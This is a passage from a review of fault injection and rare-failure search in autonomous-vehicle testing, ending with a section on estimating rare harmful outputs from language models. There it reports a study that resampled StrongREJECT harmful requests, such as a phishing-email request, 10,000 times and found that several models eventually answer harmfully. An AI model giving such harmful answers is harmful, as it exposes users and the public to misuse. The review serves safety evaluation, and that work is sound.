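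$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{\,f : \delta > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat\delta_{\mathrm{do}(f)} \le 0\,\}.$$

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here the arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the perceived road to the planned commands, the smoothed commands and the car's motion. The researchers fitted the strength of each link to simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults. They then searched as follows:

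1. Run a drive without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. In one frame, set one variable to a corrupted value, such as full throttle, and keep the recorded values of everything that does not depend on it.
3. Use the network to infer the car's most likely speed and direction in the next frame, and calculate the new stopping distance.
4. Put the fault on the list if the margin has fallen from positive to zero or below.
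5. After checking every fault type in every frame, simulate the faults on the list in full.

The notation $\mathrm{do}(f)$ marks the corrupted value as imposed by the tester. In ordinary driving records, a high throttle usually means that the road ahead is clear, so a model that learned only the correlations in those records might predict a safe outcome. An imposed throttle value does not indicate whether the road is clear. The network therefore omits the arrows that lead into the corrupted variable and keeps those that lead out of it.

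In one example, a car is travelling on a freeway at 33.5 m/s when another car moves into its lane, and the margin falls from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, the injector raises the first car's throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and it can no longer brake in time.

The search covered three drives with Apollo and took less than four hours. It listed 561 faults, which took about another 54 hours to simulate. Of these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard. The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One drive had no hazards, because no other vehicle was in the car's lane. In the other two, the dangerous moments included the first detection of a pedestrian, the start of braking, and bends with no vehicle ahead to follow.

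Jha and colleagues say their method was 3,690 times faster than exhaustive testing. That figure compares 615 days of exhaustive testing with four hours for their method, but leaves out the 54 hours of simulation. Including them reduces the advantage to about 250 times. However, the 615 days cover only one drive, while the search covered three. Adjusting for this raises the advantage to about 760 times. None of these figures includes the time spent on simulations to train the network.

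The comparison with random injection can also mislead. The 460 hazards came from a list of 295,200 pairs of fault and frame, or about one in 640, so drawing pairs at random from that list would have produced a hazard about every four days at nine minutes per run. The 5,000 random injections produced none partly because many of them used different faults, apparently including the 2,400 in the graphics processor.

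The 82% means the network was usually right when it predicted danger. How many dangerous faults it missed is unknown, because the exhaustive search was never run. The network predicted only one frame ahead and assumed linear relationships between variables, so it may well have missed faults whose effects build up slowly.

### Missing and invented vehicles

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed only the information that passes from perception to the planner. They call any false perception a hallucination, whatever its cause. In their simulation, a car must cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the left. The planner predicts when the junction will be clear and adjusts the speed so that the car arrives in a gap.

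The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without hallucinations and 9,661 with them. All the runs included ordinary sensor errors, so the baseline car's perception was also imperfect. The table shows how much each type of hallucination multiplied the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without).

| What the planner receives | Odds of collision, relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
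|---|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| No vehicles within a blocked part of the view | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| All vehicles rotated to one side | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| One vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Correct information, but late | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| All vehicles too near or too far by the same percentage | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Overall, hallucinations multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. But only about 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision, so more than 95% of the runs with hallucinations still ended without one.

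The detailed results again show that the scene matters. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, while doing the same with the third vehicle reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline, although that figure rests on only about three collisions. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but the same rotation to the left had no detectable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect. Nascimento and colleagues think the vehicles' speeds and the junction's layout probably explain many of these differences. The ranking in the table could therefore change at another junction.

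The researchers also varied how often the hallucinations occurred. At probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ detectably from the baseline. At 50%, they were 8.53 times the baseline. This pattern suggests that the hallucinations caused the additional collisions.

The results for distance are less convincing. The car's smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.60 metres less with hallucinations switched on, which Nascimento and colleagues interpret as a loss of safety margin. However, in the runs set up for permanent hallucinations, the fall is too large for hallucinations alone to explain. In those runs, the software decided once, at the start, whether a hallucination would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only 18.2% of the runs should have contained one, and the rest should have matched the baseline.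 Even if the distance had dropped to zero in every affected run, the average would have fallen by only 18.2% of 8.62 metres, or 1.57 metres, but the reported fall is 1.73 metres. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed, perhaps a change in timing when the injection software was on. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many hallucinations actually occurred, which would help to settle the question.

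The planner was also deliberately simple, and the perceived positions came from the simulator instead of a camera model. A real car might track vehicles over time and fill in a brief gap in detection. The odds therefore apply only to this planner at this junction, but other testers can inject the same six types of hallucination into more realistic software.

### Bit flips chosen by place and time

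A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every later frame until someone reloads the weight, whereas a car has a chance to recover from a wrong command that lasts one frame. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the conservative Bayesian method, studied these bit flips in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. OpenPilot's network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip, so the researchers needed a way to choose which ones to test.

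They first ranked the weights by an importance score, $I(w) = (g\,w)^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $g$ measures how sensitive the error in the predicted path is to that weight. They kept the top 100. Using recorded drives, they flipped candidate bits in these weights one at a time and measured how far each flip moved the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. They kept the bit with the largest effect and repeated the search to find a second.

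Simple rules determined when the software injected faults. For example, it injected acceleration faults when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and was less than a set time, such as 2.5 seconds, behind it. It injected steering faults when the car was moving fast enough and was already near the edge of its lane. For comparison, the researchers also injected faults at random times between 20 and 40 seconds into the run. This baseline was fairly demanding because they had chosen a period when the car was moving fast and getting close to the vehicle ahead.

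One experiment covered every combination of four traffic scenarios and five fault types, such as accelerating or steering left. Each combination ran 20 times, for a total of 400 closed-loop simulations of up to 60 seconds each.

| Choice of bits | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
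| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random among top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Random | By rule | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random among top 20 weights | By rule | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Search | By rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the choice of moment. At random moments, searching for which bits to corrupt raised the share of runs in which the car came too close from 3% to 31%. Choosing the moment by rule as well raised it to 42.25% and cut the average time from injection to the first hazard from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. But the rules increased forward collisions by only 3 percentage points and side collisions by 2, and with 400 runs per condition, differences that small could easily be chance. Timing probably matters less here than for a fault that lasts one frame because the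 network is still corrupted when the next dangerous scene arrives.

The baselines for choosing bits were weaker than they look because they flipped only sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits, which can change a weight enormously. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from the kind of bit it flipped rather than the weights it chose. A baseline that flipped random exponent bits in the same 100 weights would have separated the two effects.

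Such faults may also not often survive in a real car. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. However, this memory detects two flips in the same stored word, so the computer could stop using the network. If the two bits are in different words, the memory can repair both. The search, as the researchers describe it, may pick its bits from different weights, so the memory might repair many of the chosen pairs. The experiment is more relevant to a car without such memory, or to an attacker who can get around it.

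The weakness also appeared in a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network. In two scenarios, the chosen flips brought the car too close to the vehicle ahead in 35% of runs and caused a forward collision in 27.5%.

### A system that survives

Surviving an injected fault shows that a car can cope with that fault in that scene at that moment, as judged by the chosen safety measure. The car may have survived only because nothing was in the way, as in the Apollo drive with an empty lane. Testers can guard against this by reporting the safety margin at the moment of injection, because surviving a fault with a 2-metre margin is much stronger evidence than surviving it on an open road.

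Random injections that cause no hazard also give an upper limit on the share of faults that are hazardous. By the $3/n$ rule, 5,000 independent injections with no hazard suggest a limit of 0.06%. This limit applies only to faults and scenes drawn in the same way. The rate was higher in the list that Jha and colleagues searched, where at least 0.16% of the pairs were hazardous.

A high hazard rate from a targeted search is not an estimate of risk either. Let $\lambda_f$ be how often fault $f$ occurs per hour of driving, and $h_f$ the probability that it leads to a hazard, averaged over scenes in their natural proportions. If hazards from different faults do not overlap, the total rate is

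$$R = \sum_f \lambda_f\,h_f.$$

Fault injection helps to estimate $h_f$ if the testers draw scenes at their natural frequency or correct for having chosen dangerous ones, but it provides no information about $\lambda_f$. A missed detection that occurs every 100 hours and causes a hazard 0.1% of the time produces about 24,000 times as many hazards as a bit flip that occurs once in a billion hours and causes a hazard 42% of the time.

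The sum also omits any fault that nobody thought to inject. A car could tolerate every bit flip and still have the design weakness that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

### Injected faults and recorded faults

In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024), Yu, Tan and colleagues compared recorded failures with the faults that existing tools could inject. They reviewed 160 papers and software repositories covering layers from AI services down to the hardware they run on. They listed 57 kinds of failure, counting each layer separately, and the tools they examined could not reproduce 21 of them. These include wrong configurations, defective code, memory leaks and competition for a graphics processor.

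The faults that tools can inject do not match the failures that occur most often. The survey cites a study of deep-learning jobs in which running out of graphics memory accounted for 65% of the failures specific to deep learning. None of the tools for hardware and networks could inject that fault, while five could flip bits. The failure records come mainly from data centres, and a car's computer has a more predictable workload. Still, an overloaded processor in a car could delay perception, and Nascimento and colleagues found that a delay of 0.58 seconds was enough to triple the odds of a collision.

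Even an injected fault of the right kind may not be realistic. Yu and colleagues warn that hardware faults simulated in software may not reflect the physical processes behind real ones. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a fatal crash that Jha and colleagues describe, the car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes and revealed another vehicle, which the Tesla's software recognised too late. The cause was a design weakness, but a temporary computer fault could have caused the same delay. Engineers can therefore test whether the planner copes with late recognition by reproducing only the delay. They must also reproduce the cause if they want to test whether the car can detect the underlying problem, because a memory check cannot detect a design weakness.

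In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) measured how closely artificial faults resemble the mistakes developers make when they build a neural network. They took real mistakes and their corrections from four public collections, injected artificial faults into the corrected versions, and checked whether the same test inputs exposed both kinds of fault. For example, if 40 images expose the artificial fault, 50 expose the real one and 30 expose both, then 75% of the images that expose the artificial fault also expose the real one (30 of 40), and 50% of the images that expose either fault expose both (30 of 60). The actual calculation uses probabilities because a network turns out slightly differently each time it is trained.

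Faults injected before training, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate, resembled real mistakes significantly more closely than changes to a finished network did. They also take much longer to produce, because each one requires retraining the network. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which faults in finished networks were about 61 and 150 times faster to produce. The reason for the greater realism is not entirely clear. The tool DeepCrime, for instance, injects faults before training and also bases them on real bug reports, so either feature could be responsible.

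For the stop-sign model, this suggests that flipping bits is a bad way to imitate poor performance in snow. Testers could imitate it more closely by retraining the model without the snowy images, and then check whether the car's map or other sensors make up for the missed signs.

However, collections of real faults also have problems. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 305 faults from five collections. They checked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. After relaxing the conditions on data for one type of fault, the researchers tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. Ahmed and colleagues used three of these five collections. They kept only faults that they could reproduce,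 but a reproducible fault may still differ from the one in the original report.

Engineers would inject different faults if they took their fault models from incidents. None of the six hallucinations could reproduce Waymo's school-bus failures, because they alter only whether vehicles are present, where they are and when the planner learns about them. Engineers would have to inject the wrong prediction or the remote assistant's wrong answer, and they could do so in many scenes. Records also show how long errors last and which ones occur together. Snow can cover a sign and a camera lens at the same time, but experiments that inject one fault at a time would not test that combination. Yu and colleagues also call for tools that can inject several faults at once.

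Incidents involving one company's cars may be a poor guide to how another's will fail. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the type of error depends partly on the design of the perception software, noting that reports of braking for nonexistent objects mostly involve Tesla's camera-based system. Incident reports also leave out nearly all masked faults, but a car's internal logs could record them. If the logs showed 1,000 brief camera failures and two resulting hazards, the real value of $h_f$ would be about 0.2%. Engineers could then inject the same failures into a representative set of simulated drives and check whether the hazard rate is close to that figure.

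## Tail-sampling experiments in driving simulators

Most of the injected faults above were large, such as a missing vehicle or a throttle held at its maximum. Sensors more often make small errors, but a run of these can also cause a crash if they all push the car the same way. Such runs are hard to find by chance. For example, a simulated junction crossing with 24 time steps and four noisy measurements per step has 96 random inputs, and nearly every combination of them is harmless. Researchers use tail sampling to search for the harmful combinations.

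### Early experiments

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. The simulation covered about 2 km of a Californian freeway and included the car under test and five other vehicles, which were driven by models trained on recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, partly by boxing the car in and making the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

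The probability estimates were less convincing. For a version of the car that steered from camera images, the weighted estimate was below the plain one at all four thresholds, and less than half as large at one of them (19 against 43 dangerous runs per 100,000). The thresholds share the same runs, so a single chance error could explain all four gaps. The gaps could also arise if the proposal distribution had missed a region of failures.

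A year later, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha tested OpenPilot, which was already in use on public roads, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). Using multilevel splitting, they estimated that it failed once per 1,250 miles, with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) used the gradient of the safety measure to guide the search, but few driving simulators can supply that gradient.

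The savings can be very large when failures are easy to recognise in advance. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a slippery patch. Over ten failures, plain Monte Carlo needed an average of 30,298 runs per failure. A neural network trained to predict failures reduced this to 24, and a mixture of bell curves fitted to earlier failures reduced it to 6. Over 100 failures, plain Monte Carlo averaged 22,252 runs per failure. At that rate, a test as long as the car's training (15,000 runs) would have had about an even chance of finding no failures.

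### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second program, the agent, to make the driving software crash by the most probable route. The agent controls the sources of chance in the simulator, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. The method comes from aviation, where Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to look for near-collisions between aircraft carrying prototypes of a new collision-avoidance system. It works as follows:

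1. The simulator starts a run and gives the agent the current situation, $s_t$.
2. The agent chooses a disturbance, $x_t$, such as shifting the measured position of a lorry by half a metre.
3. The driving software reacts, and the simulator moves forward one time step.
4. The agent receives a reward. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there is a crash or time runs out.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that choices with high rewards become more frequent, and a new run begins.

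The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a crash,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the run was from a crash, and $p$ is the probability density of the disturbance. The penalty $-d$ gives the agent something to improve before it has caused its first crash. Adding up logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, so among runs that crash, the highest total goes to the most probable sequence of disturbances.

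Suppose that either one error of four standard deviations or eight errors of one standard deviation each would cause a crash. For normally distributed errors, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the total log-likelihood by $z^2/2$. The single large error lowers it by 8 and the eight small ones lower it by 4 together, so the agent should settle on the small errors, which are $e^4$ or about 55 times as probable.

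Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards crashes that happen in only one of them. This version would suit testing a software update like Waymo's in August 2025, as long as the simulator included stopped school buses.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while the agent controlled the pedestrians and the sensor errors. In two of the three set-ups, the agent made a pedestrian walk into the car, which gave the designers no information about how to improve the car. In the third, the car was at fault because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

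Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer to rank crashes by likelihood because they consider blame too subjective to write into a test. But even a likely crash may be impossible for any software to prevent, so a tester who wants to improve the car probably has to judge responsibility, at least roughly.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

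The reward in adaptive stress testing favours the single most likely crash, and a second kind of crash earns nothing extra. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead try to reproduce the whole range of failures in their natural proportions. They use a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise from examples step by step, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here, each example is a complete sequence of disturbances:

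1. Draw sequences from the natural distribution $p(x)$, simulate them and record how close each came to failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce sequences with a requested degree of danger. Set a threshold that only the least safe share of the runs has passed, for instance the worst 30%.
3. Request new sequences with degrees of danger spread evenly between the threshold and actual failure.
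4. Simulate them, add the results to the collection and move the threshold to the worst 30% of the new runs.
5. Retrain the model on the least safe cases in the collection, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The cross-entropy method also uses a moving threshold, but the neural network can represent several separate or oddly shaped failure regions that a bell curve cannot.

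Delecki and colleagues compared three methods on two systems for which they had already collected 1,000 true failures by plain Monte Carlo. In the first, a spacecraft had to touch down on a landing pad despite 400 noisy measurements, and it missed about once in 1.8 million attempts. Collecting its true failures took 2 billion runs and 520 days of processor time. In the second, an autopilot had to keep an F-16 from hitting the ground despite 1,200 noisy measurements. The table gives the share of generated runs that failed and the share of true failures that had a generated run nearby.

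| System | Method | Runs that failed | True failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy, two bell curves | 0% | – |
| Lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy, two bell curves | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures but covered almost none of their variety. Results at a simulated road junction were more mixed. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested another vehicle approaching from four directions. Plain Monte Carlo needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 of the rarest collisions, and the cross-entropy method found none. The diffusion model crashed in 21% of its runs, and those crashes covered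 80% of the true failures. For vehicles coming from the west, however, it covered only 43%.

### A commercial truck planner

Most of these tests used simple driving software. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. The researchers came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the work. They describe earlier demonstrations as almost exclusively academic. The OpenPilot test is an exception, but it used neither method.

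In the simulation, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway. At each time step, the search algorithm shifts the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. The algorithm does not otherwise change the planner and has no access to its internal workings. In adaptive stress testing, the reward is zero for a collision, while a run without a collision receives a penalty of 5,000 points plus 1,000 for each unit of distance at the closest approach.

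| | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared speed difference at impact | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision in evaluation | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

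A simple car-following formula, which many earlier studies used as their driver, crashed in 40.1% of plain Monte Carlo runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts its collision rate below about 0.15% by the $3/n$ rule, for this manoeuvre and noise. Diffusion sampling therefore found collisions at least 20 times as often as plain sampling would. The trained agent from adaptive stress testing also caused a collision in all 200 further runs, in which the researchers made the merging distance 5 metres longer or shorter.

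### Interpreting the 94.6% and the 3.1%

Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The first depends heavily on the search settings, and in trial runs with different settings the share of collisions varied from 3% to 100%. Reducing the penalty for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 500 lowered the share from 96% to 45%, but the noise in the collisions at the lower penalty was much more probable. A large penalty makes it worthwhile for the agent to use very improbable noise to cause a collision.

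The log-probabilities in the table differ by about 1,380 between the two methods, so the noise in a typical collision from adaptive stress testing was less probable by a factor of about $10^{599}$. Part of this gap may come from the length of the runs, because the totals stop at impact. Even so, the noise in the nine diffusion collisions was about as likely as that in ordinary Monte Carlo runs. An engineer with limited time should probably look at those nine first.

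They may also be more varied, but the evidence comes mainly from the lander and the F-16. Warner and colleagues did not measure how varied the nine collisions were, and nine is a small number to judge from.

Every draw from the ideal proposal distribution produces a failure, so a low collision rate is not an advantage in itself. The diffusion model for the lander produced failures in two-thirds of its runs, but it trained on 100,000 simulations, whereas the truck study was limited to 1,000. With more training, diffusion sampling might have found many more collisions that were just as likely.

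### Collisions that braking could not prevent

Warner and colleagues checked whether the truck could have stopped in time. A truck closing on another vehicle at speed $v$ across a gap $g$ must decelerate at about $v^2/(2g)$ to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs 5 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres and 10 m/s² if the gap is 5 metres, which is more than the truck's maximum of 7 m/s². In four of the nine diffusion collisions, the required deceleration exceeded this maximum, so the researchers classed them as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

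The four collisions may still be relevant to the planner's design. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration did not pass the limit until 0.23 seconds before impact. If the other vehicle cut in at the last moment, no planner could have helped. But if the truck misjudged the vehicle's position for several seconds and came too close, a more cautious planner might have kept a larger gap. The braking test does not distinguish between these two cases.

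### Grouping failures into patterns

To find out what the collisions had in common, Warner and colleagues grouped 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. Each failure is a list of position errors, one for each time step and direction. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between the lists, so that a few numbers can describe each failure. A clustering algorithm then groups the failures by these numbers.

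The researchers found three groups. They converted each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure", and replayed it in the simulator. These sequences caused collisions in all the scenarios tested. The researchers also found that errors mattered most just before impact.

The summary is loose, since the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road. The groups also partly reflect the search algorithm. A collision required the truck to perceive the other vehicle too far to the left, but the agent often shifted the perceived position to the right first, for no useful purpose. An engineer who took the whole sequence of errors as a diagnosis of the truck would be misled. Removing one part of the sequence at a time and rerunning the simulation would show which errors are necessary for the collision.

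### A noise model that nobody measured

The probabilities in the study come from a specification. Warner and colleagues assumed that position errors are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations that grow with distance:

$$\sigma_{\text{along}} = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_{\text{across}} = 0.00625\,y + 0.2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road. If the distances are in metres, a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road. The researchers did not measure these errors on real sensors, which they say would be expensive and would apply only to one set of hardware. They treat the model as an upper limit, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

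This argument works for the size of the errors but not for their timing. Adding the log-probabilities of separate time steps assumes that each error is independent of the one before. Under that assumption, the chance that an error exceeds one standard deviation to the left 20 times in a row is about one in $10^{16}$. A misaligned camera could produce such a run all day, and each error would still be of an ordinary size. Some of the collisions that look extremely improbable in the study could therefore be fairly likely on a truck with a misaligned sensor.

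The study shows that the planner can fail when its position data contain certain errors, and it gives engineers examples of these failures to work on. To calculate a crash rate from the results, the researchers would need measurements of the errors, including how long they last, and of how many times per mile vehicles merge in front of the truck. They would also have to apply the importance-sampling weights to the collisions they found.

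### Near misses and tilted distributions

Misbehaviour forecasting starts from simulated drives that ended safely, so it needs no noise model. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents a tool called Foresee. It first searches the record of a drive for vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the car, or would have done after a small change in its speed or direction. It then extracts a short section around each of the riskiest moments. Finally, it reruns each section with a change to the nearest road user, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle.

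In an evaluation with 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random, and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. The ten near misses in the truck study would be good starting points for a tool like this. However, Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from the simulator's whole range. Its checks ensure that the altered vehicle fits the scene, but they don't measure how likely a driver is to steer that way, so engineers would still have to judge which failures matter.

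Diffusion-guided search keeps a probability model and bends it towards failure. In Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, a diffusion model first learns which inputs and outcomes normally go together. A second model gives each case a danger score $S$, and the search draws from the distribution

$$p_\beta(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)},$$

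where $z$ is an input together with its outcome and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours danger. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, and failures receive 1,000 times the weight of other cases on average, half of the draws will be failures. The method simulates only one promising candidate per round and uses the result to improve the score.

In a test with a line of five cars that had to keep their distance from one another, the method broke the safety requirement after 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110 for an established tool. These counts leave out the 4,000 examples used to train the diffusion model, although one trained model can be used for many requirements. On an automatic gearbox, the method never broke three requirements that the established tool broke every time. Two of these involved gear changes, where many inputs receive the same score, so the scores can't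 guide the search. Khandait and colleagues warn that a larger $\beta$ can magnify the diffusion model's errors.

### Simulators and real roads

A simulator can produce crashes that could never happen on a real road, or leave out conditions that would cause real crashes. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how their simulator differs from real roads.

Engineers can deal with the first problem case by case, because each crash that a search finds is a specific prediction they can test. For the truck, they could add the same position errors to the output of a real truck's perception software on a test track, with a soft dummy in place of the other vehicle. This would take little effort, and if the truck brakes in time, the simulator was wrong about that case.

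The truck study bypassed the cameras and the perception model, so it could not find images that the model misreads. Its disturbances affected only the position of the nearest vehicle, so it also did not test cases where the model misses a vehicle or detects one that isn't there. Finding no failures in such a simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Researchers have tried to make the simulations more realistic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on real traffic, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) applied adaptive stress testing in more detailed simulators. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) combines virtual vehicles with physical ones on a test field. When the car under test copes well, an algorithm makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive. With a real car, the brakes and computer delays do not have to be modelled, but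 the test makes aggressive traffic more common than it is on real roads.

O'Kelly and colleagues also argue that a search can find dangerous situations even when the traffic model is inaccurate. This is a good reason to use simulators to find defects, but not to estimate how often they occur. The OpenPilot result shows how difficult such an estimate is to check. By 2019, the system had driven more than 10 million miles, which at the estimated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles would mean about 8,000 failures. Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. This does not refute their estimate, because a human driver supervises OpenPilot and a "failure" in their framework need not be a crash. A useful check would have to count the same event in the simulator and on the road.

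### Searches that collapse onto one pattern

The lander and F-16 results confirm that a search can find hundreds of failures and still miss nearly all the different kinds. One remedy, which Warner and colleagues mention, is to give the agent an extra reward for crashes unlike its earlier ones. Another is to repair the failure and search again. This works well if there are only a few failure patterns and each repair succeeds, but with a heavy tail of rare hazards, engineers could repeat it for years.

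Diffusion sampling is the more direct answer, and it did much better in the tests that measured variety. But those tests needed a large set of true failures for comparison, which testers of a reliable system don't have. Each plain Monte Carlo run of the truck took about 47 seconds. If the true collision rate were at the 0.15% limit, collecting 1,000 collisions would take about a year on one machine, or a few days on a hundred. At a rate of one in a million, it would take about 1,500 years on one machine. Until someone collects such a set or finds another way to check, nobody knows what share of the truck's possible failures the nine collisions represent.

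A search within a single manoeuvre can also find only that manoeuvre's failures, however varied its results. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test in which the car drives laps of a route among many other vehicles, so that one situation leads to the next. The test exposed a fault that appeared only when a merging vehicle was in one position relative to the car. A tester who wrote the merging scenario in advance could easily have chosen a different position and missed the fault. For the truck, Warner and colleagues plan to train both algorithms on a larger variety of scenarios.

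## Estimates of rare harmful outputs from language models

In the driving simulators, chance mostly came from outside the software under test, for example through sensor errors. With a language model, chance also enters as the answer is generated. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The program that runs the model then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can get 9,999 refusals and then a harmful answer. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness, but chat services generally keep some of it.

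Harm can therefore be rare because of the request or because of the answer. Let $p(c)$ be how often users send request $c$, and $Q(c)$ the probability that an answer to it is harmful. The overall probability of harm is

$$P_{\text{harm}} = \sum_c p(c)\,Q(c).$$

A harmful-output rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. One request in a million may contain a strange phrase that always produces a harmful answer, so the tester has to find the phrase but needs only one answer to show the problem. Alternatively, every request may carry a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. No request is then better to test than another, and the tester can only keep sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests mostly vary the requests and take only one or a few answers to each, which leaves rare answers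 largely unexamined.

At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which would mean over 2,500 such failures daily. A test of 10,000 answers would have a 99% chance of finding none. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes about three million answers with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

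### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One was for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers added no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training. They gave each request to five openly available models, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A language model judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

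| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
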